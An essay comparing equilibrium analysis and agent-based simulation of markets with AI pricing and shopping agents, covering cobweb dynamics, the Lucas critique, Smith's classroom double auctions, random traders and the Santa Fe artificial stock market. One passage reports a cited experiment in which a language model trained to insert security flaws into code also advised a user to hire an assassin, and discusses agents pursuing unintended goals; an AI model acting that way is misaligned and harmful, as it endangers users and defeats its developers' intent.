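# Agent-based simulation and equilibrium analysis of markets with many AI agents

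## Equilibrium models and agent-based models of a market

A market model is a simplified description of how buyers and sellers arrive at prices and quantities. Economists build such models in two main ways. In an equilibrium model, the economist solves for the prices and quantities at which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many agents follow rules and their interaction produces the market outcome. An agent is any participant that acts, such as a household, a firm or a piece of trading software.

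Equilibrium models and agent-based models are both much older than the AI systems that now set prices and place orders. In *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, Axtell and Farmer survey about 60 years of simulations and regard them, with a few caveats, as a complement to conventional models. That seems a sensible starting point, because economists mostly use equilibrium models to study where a market could settle and simulations to study how it behaves in the meantime.

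### Where a market comes to rest

A competitive equilibrium is a price at which the quantity buyers want equals the quantity sellers offer. Suppose that at a price p, buyers want 100 − p units and sellers offer p/2 units. At a price of 80, buyers want 20 units and sellers offer 40, so half the units go unsold. At a price of 50, buyers want 50 units and sellers offer 25, so half the demand is unmet. The two quantities are equal only at a price of about 66.7, where about 33.3 units are sold.

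Each seller in that calculation treats the price as given. This is implausible with only a few sellers, because each one's output moves the price. Economists then use Nash equilibrium instead, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by changing its own alone. Each participant plays its best reply, the action that earns it the most given what the others do. If the same buyers face four sellers who produce at no cost and each brings 20 units, the price is 100 − 80 = 20 and each seller earns 400. For any one seller, the other three bring 60 units in total, so bringing q units gives a price of 40 − q and earnings of q × (40 − q). These earnings are largest when q is 20, so no seller gains by changing its output alone.

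Economists can also solve for the number of sellers by using the free-entry condition, under which firms join the market until a further entrant expects no profit. If it costs 400 to set up in this market, four sellers just cover their costs. A fifth would bring each seller's earnings down to about 278, so it stays out.

How does the market get to four, though? If six firms do the same sum in the same week and all of them set up, each earns about 204 and loses 196. Some will have to leave, and the free-entry condition does not determine which ones or how soon. (Dynamic equilibrium models of entry do follow firms through time, but on the assumption that every firm plays a best reply at every date.)

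Adjustment is the path of prices and quantities after a change, whether or not it ends in equilibrium. Convergence means that play or prices settle at a fixed point and stay there. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, explain why adjustment matters for software in particular. Traditional game theory assumes that players choose equilibrium strategies from the start, but a pricing program lacks data on its rivals' costs and so cannot calculate such a strategy. It has to learn one, and may not reach one even if a Nash equilibrium exists.

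### The loop of an agent-based model

To build an agent-based model, as Farmer (2025), in *Quantitative agent-based models*, describes it, the modeller picks the agents that matter, gives each one a method for making decisions, writes software that mimics the market's institutions, and lets time run. Every timestep goes round the same loop:

1. Each agent observes whatever is visible to it: past prices, its own stock and profit, perhaps its rivals' prices.
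2. Each agent applies its rule to those observations and decides on a price, a bid or a quantity.
3. The program carries out the trades that the market's own rules allow, and works out the prices and profits that follow.
4. The program updates the state of the market. Stocks and bank balances change, agents that learn revise their rules, firms may enter or leave, and the modeller may add a shock from outside. Then the loop starts again.

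The modeller can have the agents all decide at once, without seeing each other's decisions, or take turns, with the program updating the market after each turn. The modeller doesn't impose an equilibrium at any step. Some simulations reach one anyway, while in others the agents keep adjusting for as long as the program runs.

An agent-based model consists mostly of its agents' decision rules. An adaptive rule changes an agent's action in response to what has happened. Farmer gives the example of a house seller who looks up recent sales of comparable houses and asks about 5% more. If the house has not sold after a month or so, the seller cuts the price by about 10%, and keeps cutting it until the house sells or the seller gives up. This rule takes a few lines of "if" and "else" in a program, but is rather awkward to write as an equation. Modellers get such rules from experts, from data on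 past decisions, from experiments with people, or from a learning algorithm that improves an agent's choices as the simulation runs. They may give an agent a goal, but they do not assume that it finds the best way to reach it.

The agent in the loop can also be a large language model. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) put six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, two OpenAI models since superseded, through 50 rounds of a price-forecasting experiment that earlier researchers had run on people. In every round, the program sends each model its instructions, the price history and its own earlier forecasts, and the model writes out some reasoning and then a forecast. The program averages the six forecasts, computes the actual price from the average, and credits each model with earnings based on its accuracy. In one version, the price is 20/21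 × (123 − average forecast), plus a little noise. A high average forecast therefore produces a low price, as when farmers expect a high price and all plant more. The equilibrium price is 60, because if every model forecasts 60, the actual price is also 60, apart from the noise.

### A worked example: sellers who go by last period's price

Economists call the farmers' problem the cobweb model, and a stripped-down version shows what an equilibrium calculation leaves open. The price is 100 minus the quantity on sale. Sellers must decide how much to produce before they know the price, and they expect last period's price to repeat itself, so they supply s times last period's price. The number s measures how strongly they respond. This gives

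price now = 100 − s × (price last period).

At equilibrium, the price stays the same from one period to the next, so price = 100 − s × price, which gives price = 100/(1 + s). This equilibrium exists for every positive s. The price is 66.7 when s = 0.5 and 40 when s = 1.5.

Now start both markets at a price of 41 and run them.

| Period | s = 0.5 | s = 1.5 | s = 1.5, cautious sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
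| 0 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 1 | 79.5 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| 2 | 60.25 | 42.25 | 40.4 |
| 3 | 69.9 | 36.6 | 39.9 |
| 4 | 65.1 | 45.1 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 67.5 | 32.4 | 40.0 |
| 6 | 66.3 | 51.4 | 40.0 |

With s = 0.5, the price overshoots, comes back, and converges to 66.7. With s = 1.5, it starts one unit away from equilibrium and swings wider each period. This happens because the equation multiplies the price's distance from equilibrium by −s every period, so the price alternates between too high and too low. The distance shrinks if s is below 1 and grows if s is above 1. If s is exactly 1, the price repeats the same two values forever. By the eleventh period of the s = 1.5 run, the formula gives a negative price. If the modeller stops prices at zero, the market enters an endless cycle in which sellers produce nothing, the price jumps to 100, they produce 150 units, and the price falls back to zero.

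Nobody could tell these two cases apart using only the equilibrium calculation. It gives 66.7 in one market and 40 in the other, and both are valid equilibria.

A defender of equilibrium analysis could fairly reply that the sellers in the middle column are foolish, because they keep expecting last period's price even though they are wrong every time and their errors grow. If they all understood the market, they would forecast 40, supply 60 units, and see a price of 40. Economists use the term "rational expectations" for forecasts that agree with how the market works. But sellers can reach that price with much less than full understanding. Those in the last column also begin by expecting 41 and respond just as strongly to the price they expect, but they move their forecast only halfway towards the latest price each period. The price is within a tenth of a unit of 40 by period 3.

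The explosion therefore depends on both the forecasting rule and the strength of the response, and a small error in the modeller's choice of rule can make the predicted market behaviour completely wrong. Equilibrium models can also predict poorly. *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which compares simulations of the cobweb market using software learners with laboratory data, reports that rational expectations and standard learning agents both predicted the experimental data poorly.

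In the forecasting experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the factor 20/21, or about 0.95, corresponds to s, which puts the experiment close to the dividing line. If forecasters repeated the last price, they would converge, but about 9% of the original distance would remain after 50 rounds. The researchers who designed the original experiment wanted convergence to be slow so that they could observe the effect of expectations.

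### What outsiders know about AI agents in markets

If results depend so heavily on rules, it matters who knows them, and this varies a lot among the AI agents that take part in markets.

The simplest pricing strategies are fixed rules, such as "lower prices by 5% if inventory exceeds target levels", which Axtell and Farmer use as an example. A person writes such a rule and can read it. A competitor sees only the prices, but may be able to work out the rule from enough of them and some idea of the stock levels.

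Other sellers use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. The program tries a price, observes the profit, and shifts towards prices that have done well. In the usual case, as Bichler and colleagues describe it, the program observes only the profit from the price it charged, not what another price would have earned. An outsider who knew the algorithm and its settings could run a copy, but the copy might not charge the same price. The original's price depends on everything it has tried before, and its owner keeps that history.

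A language-model agent is a large language model that takes actions such as bidding, pricing or buying. Even its developer has no explicit decision rule to inspect. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a network with hundreds of billions of parameters that goes through several rounds of further training, with filters and system prompts (standing instructions that the operator adds to the user's request) then added, which are generally hidden. They conclude that although these agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They also note that researchers can run experiments on AI agents at a larger scale and lower cost than on people. Anyone with access to a model can put it in the same market a thousand times and record what it does. However, the agent may behave differently in a real market, where someone other than the researcher writes its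 prompt.

Published documentation fills few of these gaps. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used, general-purpose agents and asked the developers for corrections. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, and only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Most agents do not by default disclose to the people they deal with that they are AI, so an outsider may not know how many of a market's participants are software. Nearly all 30 agents run on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, which is useful information for a modeller. But Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not test behaviour, so their index is evidence about disclosure and offers little information about how any of these agents would bid.

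Most markets with AI agents also contain people. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) introduces the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another, and "permeability" for how much the sandbox and the human economy outside it can affect each other. According to the paper, a useful sandbox can never be entirely sealed. A modeller therefore also has to supply rules for how the people behave.

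### Three meanings of "reveal"

People say that a simulation reveals how a market behaves, and they can mean three things by it that need very different evidence.

They may mean that something can happen, which one run is enough to show. Axtell and Farmer call each run a "sufficiency theorem" because it shows that if agents start in particular states and follow particular rules, they end up in certain other states after a given number of interactions. The s = 1.5 run proves that a market with an equilibrium at 40 can move away from it for ever. This result holds even if the model is unrealistic, but it is not evidence that real markets do the same.

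They may mean how often something happens under stated conditions. To find out, the modeller runs the simulation many times with different random numbers, starting points or parameters, and counts the runs in which it happens. If the modeller draws s uniformly from between 0 and 2, half the markets settle, but only a quarter do if the range is 0 to 4. Both figures are exactly right, but they aren't evidence about farmers because the modeller chose the range.

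When the agents are language models, the conditions include settings that an economist might not think to report. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and the memory, which is the number of rounds of its own earlier reasoning that the model can see. Their markets reproduced the broad patterns of the human experiments when the temperature was high and the memory covered at least three rounds. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which also has six language-model agents forecasting prices over 50 steps, uses a memory of two rounds. How often markets of language models settle down can't be stated without specifying the model, the prompt and these settings.

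Or they may mean a forecast of a real market. A forecast requires calibration, which is setting the model's parameters to match data, and validation, which is testing the model against facts that were not used to build it. In the cobweb market, the modeller would have to measure s, find out how sellers actually form their expectations, and then predict prices that have not yet been observed. A simulation's finding transfers if it also holds in the real market. Axtell and Farmer, who advocate agent-based modelling, write that efforts to build models from data on individual behaviour, the kind they most hope to use for prediction, "are still in their infancy". Farmer argues, though, that a few agent-based models already forecast about as well as mainstream ones.

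For AI agents, the data for such a test are better on pricing than on buying. Algorithms already drive price setting on digital platforms, as Hadfield and Koh note, so researchers can compare a simulation of pricing software with real prices. Data on AI buyers are scarcer. According to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, cites figures from the payment company Stripe showing that AI agents placed about $20 million of orders through it between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026. That equals one dollar in 2,000 of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe handled over the same days a year earlier. Stripe is only one company, and its head of economic research describes the technology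 as three months old. Researchers can simulate a market full of AI shoppers to see what might happen and how often, but they have almost no real market yet in which to check a forecast.

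## The case for equilibrium analysis

Suppose a government taxes the cobweb market with s = 1.5 at 10 per unit. Sellers keep the price minus 10, so they supply 1.5 × (price − 10) units, and the price settles where

price = 100 − 1.5 × (price − 10).

The tax raises the equilibrium price from 40 to 46, so buyers pay 6 more, sellers keep 4 less, and sales fall from 60 units to 54. An economist can work this out without knowing how sellers forecast prices. To simulate the market, the modeller must first pick a forecasting rule, and the result depends on which one. If sellers expect last period's price to repeat itself, prices swing more and more widely with or without the tax. With the cautious sellers, the price after the tax settles at 46.

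Equilibrium analysis appeals to economists partly because it spares them this choice. They specify what participants want and can do, and derive behaviour from that. Even Farmer, who wants economists to use agent-based models far more, concedes that mainstream economics has clear methods for modelling behaviour and that the rules in agent-based models are ad hoc, although modellers can ground them in data.

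Equilibrium analysis also provides theorems about welfare. An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The first welfare theorem states that a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, and the second that any efficient allocation can be an equilibrium if the government first redistributes what people own. Both depend on conditions that real markets often break, such as the absence of market power, but an economist who finds an inefficient market knows which conditions to check. A simulation can measure the gains from trade in every run, but it doesn't provide a general explanation of why they are high or low.

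Probably the most persuasive argument is that any outcome other than an equilibrium is unlikely to last, because by definition it leaves someone an opportunity to gain by acting differently. In the endless cobweb cycle, any seller who noticed the pattern could produce in the periods when nobody else does and sell at nearly 100, and enough sellers doing so would end the cycle. Anyone who forecasts an outcome other than an equilibrium should therefore explain why nobody takes the opportunity. The argument is stronger for software, because an owner can replace a program that loses money.

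### The Lucas critique

In the early 1970s, economists tested policies on large statistical models of the economy. Each equation described past behaviour, such as how much people spent out of their income. To test a policy, economists changed the policy variables, left the equations alone, and ran the model forward. In other words, they used

next state = F(current state, policy, θ, chance)

and treated θ, the numbers that describe behaviour, as fixed. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected that θ depends on the policy. People decide how much to spend or invest partly by forecasting what the government will do, so a new policy gives them a reason to follow new rules. Rules that economists estimate under one policy therefore change under another.

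One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs 100 and the credit is 10% of the price. The machine loses 15% of its value a year and capital costs the firm 14% a year, as in Lucas's calculation. If we leave aside taxes on profits, using the machine for a year costs the firm the purchase price plus a year's interest, minus the machine's value at the end of the year.

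| | Price plus interest | Value after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 114 | 85 | 29 |
| Permanent credit | 102.6 | 76.5 | 26.1 |
| Credit for this year only | 102.6 | 85 | 17.6 |

A permanent credit makes used machines cheaper too, because next year's buyers can still get a new one for 90. It therefore saves the firm only 2.9. A credit that everyone knows will disappear saves 11.4, almost four times as much, so firms rush to buy while it lasts. The standard estimates treated every credit as permanent. Lucas also allowed for firms that hold back because they expect a credit soon. If the credit is absent for five years on average and then lasts one year, its effect is about 4.5 times the standard estimate, and in an extreme case it is about 7 times. (Lucas thought the 4.5 would probably be somewhat lower if firms adjusted more slowly.)

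An agent-based model with fixed rules is open to the same objection. Suppose a modeller estimates from past sales how long house sellers wait before cutting the price. If the city then taxes empty houses, sellers have a reason to cut sooner. A simulation that keeps the old rule will get the effect of the tax wrong, even if it fitted past sales well.

Lucas's argument allows good forecasts of a policy's effects only when the policy follows a rule that the people affected understand. He thought no model that economists could conceive of would predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions. He also accepted that the statistical models forecast well over short periods, and thought his critique mattered only occasionally for that purpose. A modeller forecasting next week's prices under unchanged rules can therefore mostly ignore it.

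### Farmer's reply

Farmer accepts that the Lucas critique can apply to fixed rules but points out that many simple rules, such as "imitate the best" and "trial and error", adapt by themselves when circumstances change. Other rules come from regulation. In one of Farmer's models, banks manage their risk as the international standard Basel II requires, and if the standard changes, the modeller changes the rule.

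Farmer proposes using learning algorithms to model situations where people would rethink their behaviour. The modeller trains the agents under the old policy, trains them again under the new one, and assumes that they switch from the old behaviour to the new when the policy changes. This answers the charge that simulated agents can't respond to policy. However, it brings back a choice that equilibrium analysis avoids, because the modeller must pick from many learning algorithms that aren't equally effective. Farmer acknowledges this and calls for research into which ones best match real people, but also notes that different algorithms often lead to similar behaviour. The problem is easier when the market's participants are reinforcement-learning programs, because the modeller can at least train the same kind of program that firms use.

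Farmer objects to equilibrium analysis only for some problems. He regards Nash equilibrium as a great model of how people play tic-tac-toe, where children soon learn to force a draw, but a useless one for chess, where nobody has worked out even one equilibrium. On this view, equilibrium analysis should work where participants can easily solve their decision problem. But a market may also reach an equilibrium that none of its participants could have calculated.

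### Smith's classroom markets

*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) reports tests of this on students, starting in 1955. Each buyer received a card showing the most they could pay for a unit of an imaginary good, and each seller a card showing the least they could accept. Nobody knew what was on the other cards. In each trading period, which lasted five to ten minutes, anyone could raise a hand and call out a bid or an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept it. Economists call this a double auction, because both buyers and sellers name prices. In the basic version, each pair that traded dropped out until the next period, when everyone started again with the same card.

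Smith knew all the cards and could calculate the competitive equilibrium. The table gives the average price, in dollars, in five of the ten tests.

| Test | Equilibrium | Period 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: buyers and sellers mirror each other | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.03 | |
| 6: every seller would accept 4.00 or less | 10.75 | 5.29 | 7.17 | 9.06 | 10.90 | | |
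| 7: buyers have much less to gain than sellers | 3.40 | 2.12 | 2.91 | 3.23 | 3.32 | 3.33 | 3.34 |
| 4: all sellers have the same minimum | 3.10 | 3.53 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.32 | | |
| 8: only sellers name prices | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 2.12 | 2.12 | | |

In eight of the ten tests, prices moved strongly towards equilibrium. Test 6 is the most impressive, because prices began at about half the equilibrium price and were within 15 cents of it by the fourth period. These markets had at most a few dozen traders, who knew only their own cards and what they had heard in the room.

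The two exceptions were tests 4 and 8. In test 4, a seller who traded at the equilibrium price made no profit, and the sellers held out for about 20 cents more. When Smith later paid traders their profits in real money, plus about five cents for each trade, every trade in the third period was at exactly 3.10. In test 8, five buyers paid between 2.69 and 2.80 in the first period and then watched others pay as little as 2.00. After that, they refused high offers, and the price stayed below equilibrium. Smith meant this test to resemble an ordinary retail market, and online shops also post prices for buyers to take or leave. The strongest evidence for equilibrium therefore comes from a kind of market that most AI shopping agents won't encounter.

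Smith's markets were also less tidy after a shock. When Smith raised demand in test 5, the average price overshot the new equilibrium of 3.45 and reached 3.68, then fell to 3.52 in the next period. In a pilot experiment, sellers decided each period whether to produce at all, and lost their costs if they produced a unit and failed to sell it. That market approached equilibrium more slowly than the others. Smith otherwise held supply and demand constant for several periods at a time to give the market a chance to settle, and warned that real markets rarely get this chance. (Researchers have since put language models in the students' place.)

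### Traders who bid at random

To test how much such success depends on traders' intelligence, Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that a buyer never paid more than the good was worth to it and a seller never accepted less than its cost. Allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that a market realises, was close to 100%. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and not from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

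Smith's first test helps explain how this can happen. The buyers' and sellers' limits both ran from 0.75 to 3.25 in steps of 25 cents, so the largest possible total gain was 7.50. If a seller with a cost of 2.25 takes the place of one with a cost of 1.75, the total gain falls by 0.50 and efficiency is still 93%. The budget rule prevents any trade that loses money. A program that can bid anything up to 3.25 will also beat the standing bid more often than one that must stop at 1.00, so units tend to go to the buyers who value them most.

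A defender of equilibrium analysis can use this result to argue that the theory's prediction of efficiency holds even when its assumption about behaviour is completely false. An agent-based modeller can reply that Gode and Sunder found this by running an agent-based simulation with fixed rules. The result is also about efficiency, which does not require trading at the equilibrium price. In Smith's first test, the right six buyers and six sellers would gain a total of 7.50 whether they all traded at 2.00 or at six different prices.

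Later work extended the finding and showed its limits. Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004), in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, found that random traders also reach Pareto-efficient allocations in an economy with two goods. But the original model allows traders to draw new random offers. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes that assumption, and the budget rule is then no longer enough for efficiency. Market rules also matter in this case, and learning helps a great deal, though it is mildly harmful when traders can draw again.

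*Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* reports that "smart" simulated traders can lower a market's efficiency, and that restricting them can raise it. In *Agent-Based Models of Financial Markets*, Chan, LeBaron and colleagues (1999) had learning programs trade a stock in a double auction. In several designs, the price reached the level predicted by rational expectations. It never reached that level when the programs differed both in what they knew and in how much they valued the stock's payout, although it had in an earlier laboratory experiment with human traders. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, concludes from such simulations that only some market outcomes are robust to differences in traders' intelligence.

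Models of random traders sometimes even predict better than equilibrium theory. In theory, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price should have no effect, since nobody wants to trade at prices that high. In the laboratory it does have an effect, and Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, found that random traders reproduce many, though not all, of the discrepancies between theory and experiment.

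### Whether AI agents fit the theory better than people

Hadfield and Koh set out an argument for keeping existing economic models and relabelling the people in them as AI agents, though they reject that conclusion. Equilibrium theory assumes that participants optimise, and software might do this more reliably than people, whose choices can be affected by resentment at having overpaid. Developers build AI agents to achieve objectives with the actions and information available to them, and economists describe decision-makers in the same way. The standard mathematical framework for designing such agents is a special case of a problem that economists already study. In some experiments, language models also make choices consistent with maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

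Hadfield and Koh resist this partly because an agent's real goal may differ from the intended one. They compare a developer's reward to an employment contract, which can never cover every situation. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a language model to put security flaws into code. The model also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin, which nobody would have predicted from its training objective. An economist who wrote down the intended goal and solved for the equilibrium would be solving the wrong model.

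They also think there is too little evidence on how AI agents behave, and they cite work that questions whether language models have stable preferences. If an agent's preferences change with the wording of a request, an economist can't use its choices in one setting to predict its choices in another. An earlier version of their chapter added that the top model of 2024 scored only 33% better than guessing on tests of strategic economic reasoning. Models have become far more capable since then, so this objection is now much weaker. The concern about goals remains, because a better optimiser can still pursue a goal that nobody intended.

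Another worry is that interaction can magnify small differences between AI agents and people. Suppose 10,000 shopping agents each buy one unit too many or one too few. If the errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, they mostly cancel, and total demand will typically be off by about 100 units. If every agent errs in the same direction, demand will be off by 10,000 units and the price will move. Hadfield and Koh conclude that AI mistakes do not distort prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average to zero. The second condition looks doubtful when nearly all widely used agents run on three families of models.

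Equilibrium analysis is still useful despite these problems. Economists can build AI agents' mistakes into the model, as Dai and Koh did in 2024. They found that these mistakes can change demand in a way that lowers prices, and that consumers may gain overall. Software may also create new equilibria. Two people who play the prisoner's dilemma once have no reason to cooperate. But if two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates only when the other is identical, neither owner gains by switching to a program that cheats, so cooperation is an equilibrium.

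### Equilibrium models built for AI agents

Economists have begun to build such models. In a 2025 model by Liang, which Hadfield and Koh summarise, people search for a partner or match through "AI clones" that represent them slightly inaccurately. When enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by having their clones search an infinite population.

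Garnier (2026), in *A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems*, models a group of language-model agents coordinated by a central program, the orchestrator. Each agent is a firm, the orchestrator is the only consumer, and the prices are internal weights on qualities such as speed and accuracy. Garnier assumes that the agents can't learn and that any mixture of two feasible performances is also feasible. From these and some more technical assumptions, Garnier proves that an equilibrium exists and that both welfare theorems hold. If each update shrinks the distance between any two states of the system, the equilibrium is unique and the system converges to it.

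The existence proof has a gap, though, because its updating rule moves each agent's output towards what the orchestrator demands, regardless of the agent's profit. The system can therefore settle where agents aren't maximising profit, although the definition of equilibrium requires them to. In any case, a system with one consumer and a central coordinator is more like a company than a market. The model excludes agents with their own objectives, agents that learn, and entry and exit, which Garnier leaves for later work.

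Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, come closer to a market. In their simplest model, two agents, A and B, share a fixed stock of money. In every period, A spends a fraction p of its money on B's product and the rest on producing for itself, which keeps the money at home. B spends a fraction q on A's product. The fractions never change, and each agent chooses its own to maximise its utility per period in the long run. Over time, A's share of the money settles at q/(p + q), so the more A buys from B, the less money A has. If A gets a units of utility from each dollar it spends at home and b from each dollar it spends on B's product, its long-run utility is

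q × [pb + (1 − p)a] / (p + q).

This rises with p only if q × (b − a) is greater than a. Since q can't exceed 1, B's product must be more than twice as good per dollar as A's own for A to gain by buying it. Suppose B spends all its money on A's product, a is 1 and b is 1.5. If A buys nothing, it ends up with all the money and a utility of 1. If A spends everything on B's product, it keeps half the money and gets 0.75, even though B's product is 50% better than its own. With more than two agents, Cai and colleagues find equilibria in which the most powerful AI agents contribute nothing to the less capable ones.

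That result, and the paper's title, depend heavily on the assumptions. The model fixes utility per dollar, so a powerful AI agent that loses its customers can't win them back by cutting its price. In most markets it could, and a low enough price would take its product past the doubling mark. Cai and colleagues didn't have to choose a behavioural rule because they used equilibrium analysis, but they still had to choose how money circulates and whether prices can change, and those choices led to their result.

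The model also has more than one equilibrium. Suppose each agent starts with half the money and gets 1 unit of utility per dollar spent at home and 3 per dollar spent on the other's product. If neither buys from the other, each gets 0.5 per period. This is an equilibrium because an agent that starts buying alone will eventually lose all its money. It is also an equilibrium for both to spend half their money on the other's product, which gives each 1, or all of it, which gives each 1.5. The definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't rank the three. Whether two real agents would end up with 0.5 or 1.5 depends on the strategies they start with and how they adjust them, and the model includes neither.

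## The case for agent-based simulation

Economists who simulate markets start with how participants adjust. Many trace their approach to 1987, when ten economists and ten natural scientists spent ten days at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico discussing the global economy as an evolving complex system. In their *Introduction* to a recent volume from the institute, Mealy, Bednar and colleagues credit that workshop with starting a new field, complexity economics. Leigh Tesfatsion and others call these simulations agent-based computational economics, and she co-edited a handbook on them in 2006.

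Complexity economists argue that market participants differ from one another, can't compute the best action, and change the market by responding to it. If so, a market's outcome can depend on the path it takes, and prices can fluctuate even when nothing happens outside the market.

### Why traders cannot deduce a price

Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996), in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, make this argument for stocks. Suppose a stock pays a dividend of 5 every period and the interest rate is 5%. If traders expect to have 105 next period (a price of 100 plus the dividend), they will pay 100 today. But to justify expecting a price of 100, a trader has to predict what the other traders will then expect for the period after that, and so on without end. If all traders are identical and know it, they can avoid this regress. They share one forecast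 of dividends, and the price is the value of all future dividends, discounted at the interest rate, which is again 100.

If traders reasonably interpret the same news differently, no trader can deduce what the others expect, or what the others think everyone else expects. Arthur and colleagues stress that even an infinitely intelligent trader would have this problem. Traders have to guess how the market works, test their guesses against prices, and keep the ones that predict well.

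This shows that traders can't find an equilibrium by reasoning, but they might still reach one, as Smith's students did even though they knew only their own cards.

Computing the best action can also be impossible because the problem has too many variables. Farmer notes that computers typically can't solve optimisation problems with dozens of continuous variables, and asks how people could be expected to do better. An agent-based model avoids this problem because each agent only follows its rule, so a laptop can run a model with millions of agents.

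To explain why prices might move without outside shocks, Farmer uses the example of a man balancing a pole on his hand. The pole wobbles even in a still room because the man reacts late and overshoots. Mainstream macroeconomic models normally settle down unless something disturbs them, so economists who use them need an outside shock to explain a crisis like the one in 2008. Farmer thinks the economy produced much of that crisis by itself.

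### The Santa Fe artificial stock market

Arthur and colleagues built a simulated stock market to find out whether traders who make guesses and test them would reach the equilibrium. In *Building the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market*, LeBaron recalls that the team wanted to put very little into the system at the start and "let evolution do most of the work".

In the main experiments, 25 traders divide their money between a bond that pays fixed interest and a stock whose dividend varies randomly around an average. Each trader has 100 forecasting rules. A rule consists of a condition, such as "the price is above its average over the last 100 periods", and a forecast, which is a number a times the current price plus dividend, plus a number b. The conditions refer to a list of 12 yes-or-no descriptions of the market. For each one, a rule can require a yes, require a no, or ignore it. Every period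 runs as follows:

1. The program announces the dividend and works out which descriptions are true.
2. Each trader picks out the rules whose conditions match and combines the forecasts of the most accurate ones.
3. Each trader decides how many shares to hold. Suppose the price is 80 and the bond pays 10%. A trader who expects 92 next period expects to gain 4 more per share than from the bond, and one who expects 96 wants twice as many shares. Traders want fewer shares if their forecasts have been unreliable.
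4. The program sets the price at which the traders together want exactly the shares that exist.
5. One period later, the traders see how accurate their forecasts were and update each rule's record.

From time to time, a genetic algorithm replaces a trader's worst rules. It makes new ones by copying good rules with random changes, called mutations, or by combining parts of two good rules.

In the rational-expectations equilibrium, all traders make the same forecast from the current price and dividend, and the 12 descriptions are useless. Traders who use past price trends (technical trading) have therefore departed from this equilibrium. The team ran the market 25 times at each of two rule-revision speeds, for 250,000 periods per run.

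| | Revision every 1,000 periods | Revision every 250 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Shares traded per 10,000 periods | 2,461 | 7,784 |
| Excess kurtosis (how common extreme price changes are; 0 for a bell curve) | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Technical trading | Dies out | Persists |
| Bubbles and crashes | None | Temporary ones |

When traders revised their forecasting rules slowly, they reached the equilibrium. Nearly everyone was forecasting correctly, so any unusual rule proved inaccurate and disappeared. When traders revised their rules faster, several could by chance hold rules that predicted a price rise would continue. Their buying then raised the price, so their rules survived. The team also removed some successful traders from the market and put them back much later with their old rules. These traders then did worse than average, which suggests that the market had changed in the meantime.

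The same traders in the same market can thus reach equilibrium or miss it depending on how often they revise their rules. Arthur and colleagues called the faster speed more realistic, but they had no data to support this, and a period in the model doesn't correspond to any particular length of time. The simulation also matches real markets only loosely. LeBaron, Arthur and Palmer (1999), in *Time series properties of an artificial stock market*, report that it reproduces several well-known features of real prices, but extreme daily price changes are usually far more common in real stocks than a kurtosis of 0.34 implies.

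Part of the result came from a programming choice. Ehrentreich (2002), in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, rebuilt the market and found a bias in how the genetic algorithm mutated rules. When a mutation hit a description, the rule switched between using and ignoring it in two cases out of three. Rules ignore almost all descriptions, so most of these switches brought descriptions into use. If rules use 4% of descriptions, about 65% of the descriptions that mutations hit will be in use afterwards. Faster revision means more mutations, so technical trading appeared to increase whether or not it helped anyone.

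In *A Corrected Version of the Santa Fe Institute Artificial Stock Market Model*, Ehrentreich (2004) corrected the bias, and the traders then learned to ignore the descriptions at every speed of revision. Prices still departed from the equilibrium when revision was fast, but according to the paper, it had to be much faster than the original team had reported.

The finding of two regimes therefore still holds in a weaker form, but the explanation that technical trading causes the complex regime fails. Arthur and colleagues had checked for this kind of problem by varying the parameters and the way traders learned, and had concluded that the complex regime was not an artefact. But such checks can miss a bias present in every version of a program, and other researchers had already built on the technical-trading result by the time Ehrentreich found the bias.

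### Booms and crashes with the shocks switched off

The other classic example is about banks. A bank's leverage is its assets divided by its equity, which is what would be left after paying all its debts. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and equity of 10, so its leverage is 10. If the assets lose 5% of their value, equity falls to 5 and leverage rises to 19. To get back to 10, the bank must sell 45 of its 95 in assets and repay debt. If the bank is large, these sales push the price down further, and it has to sell again.

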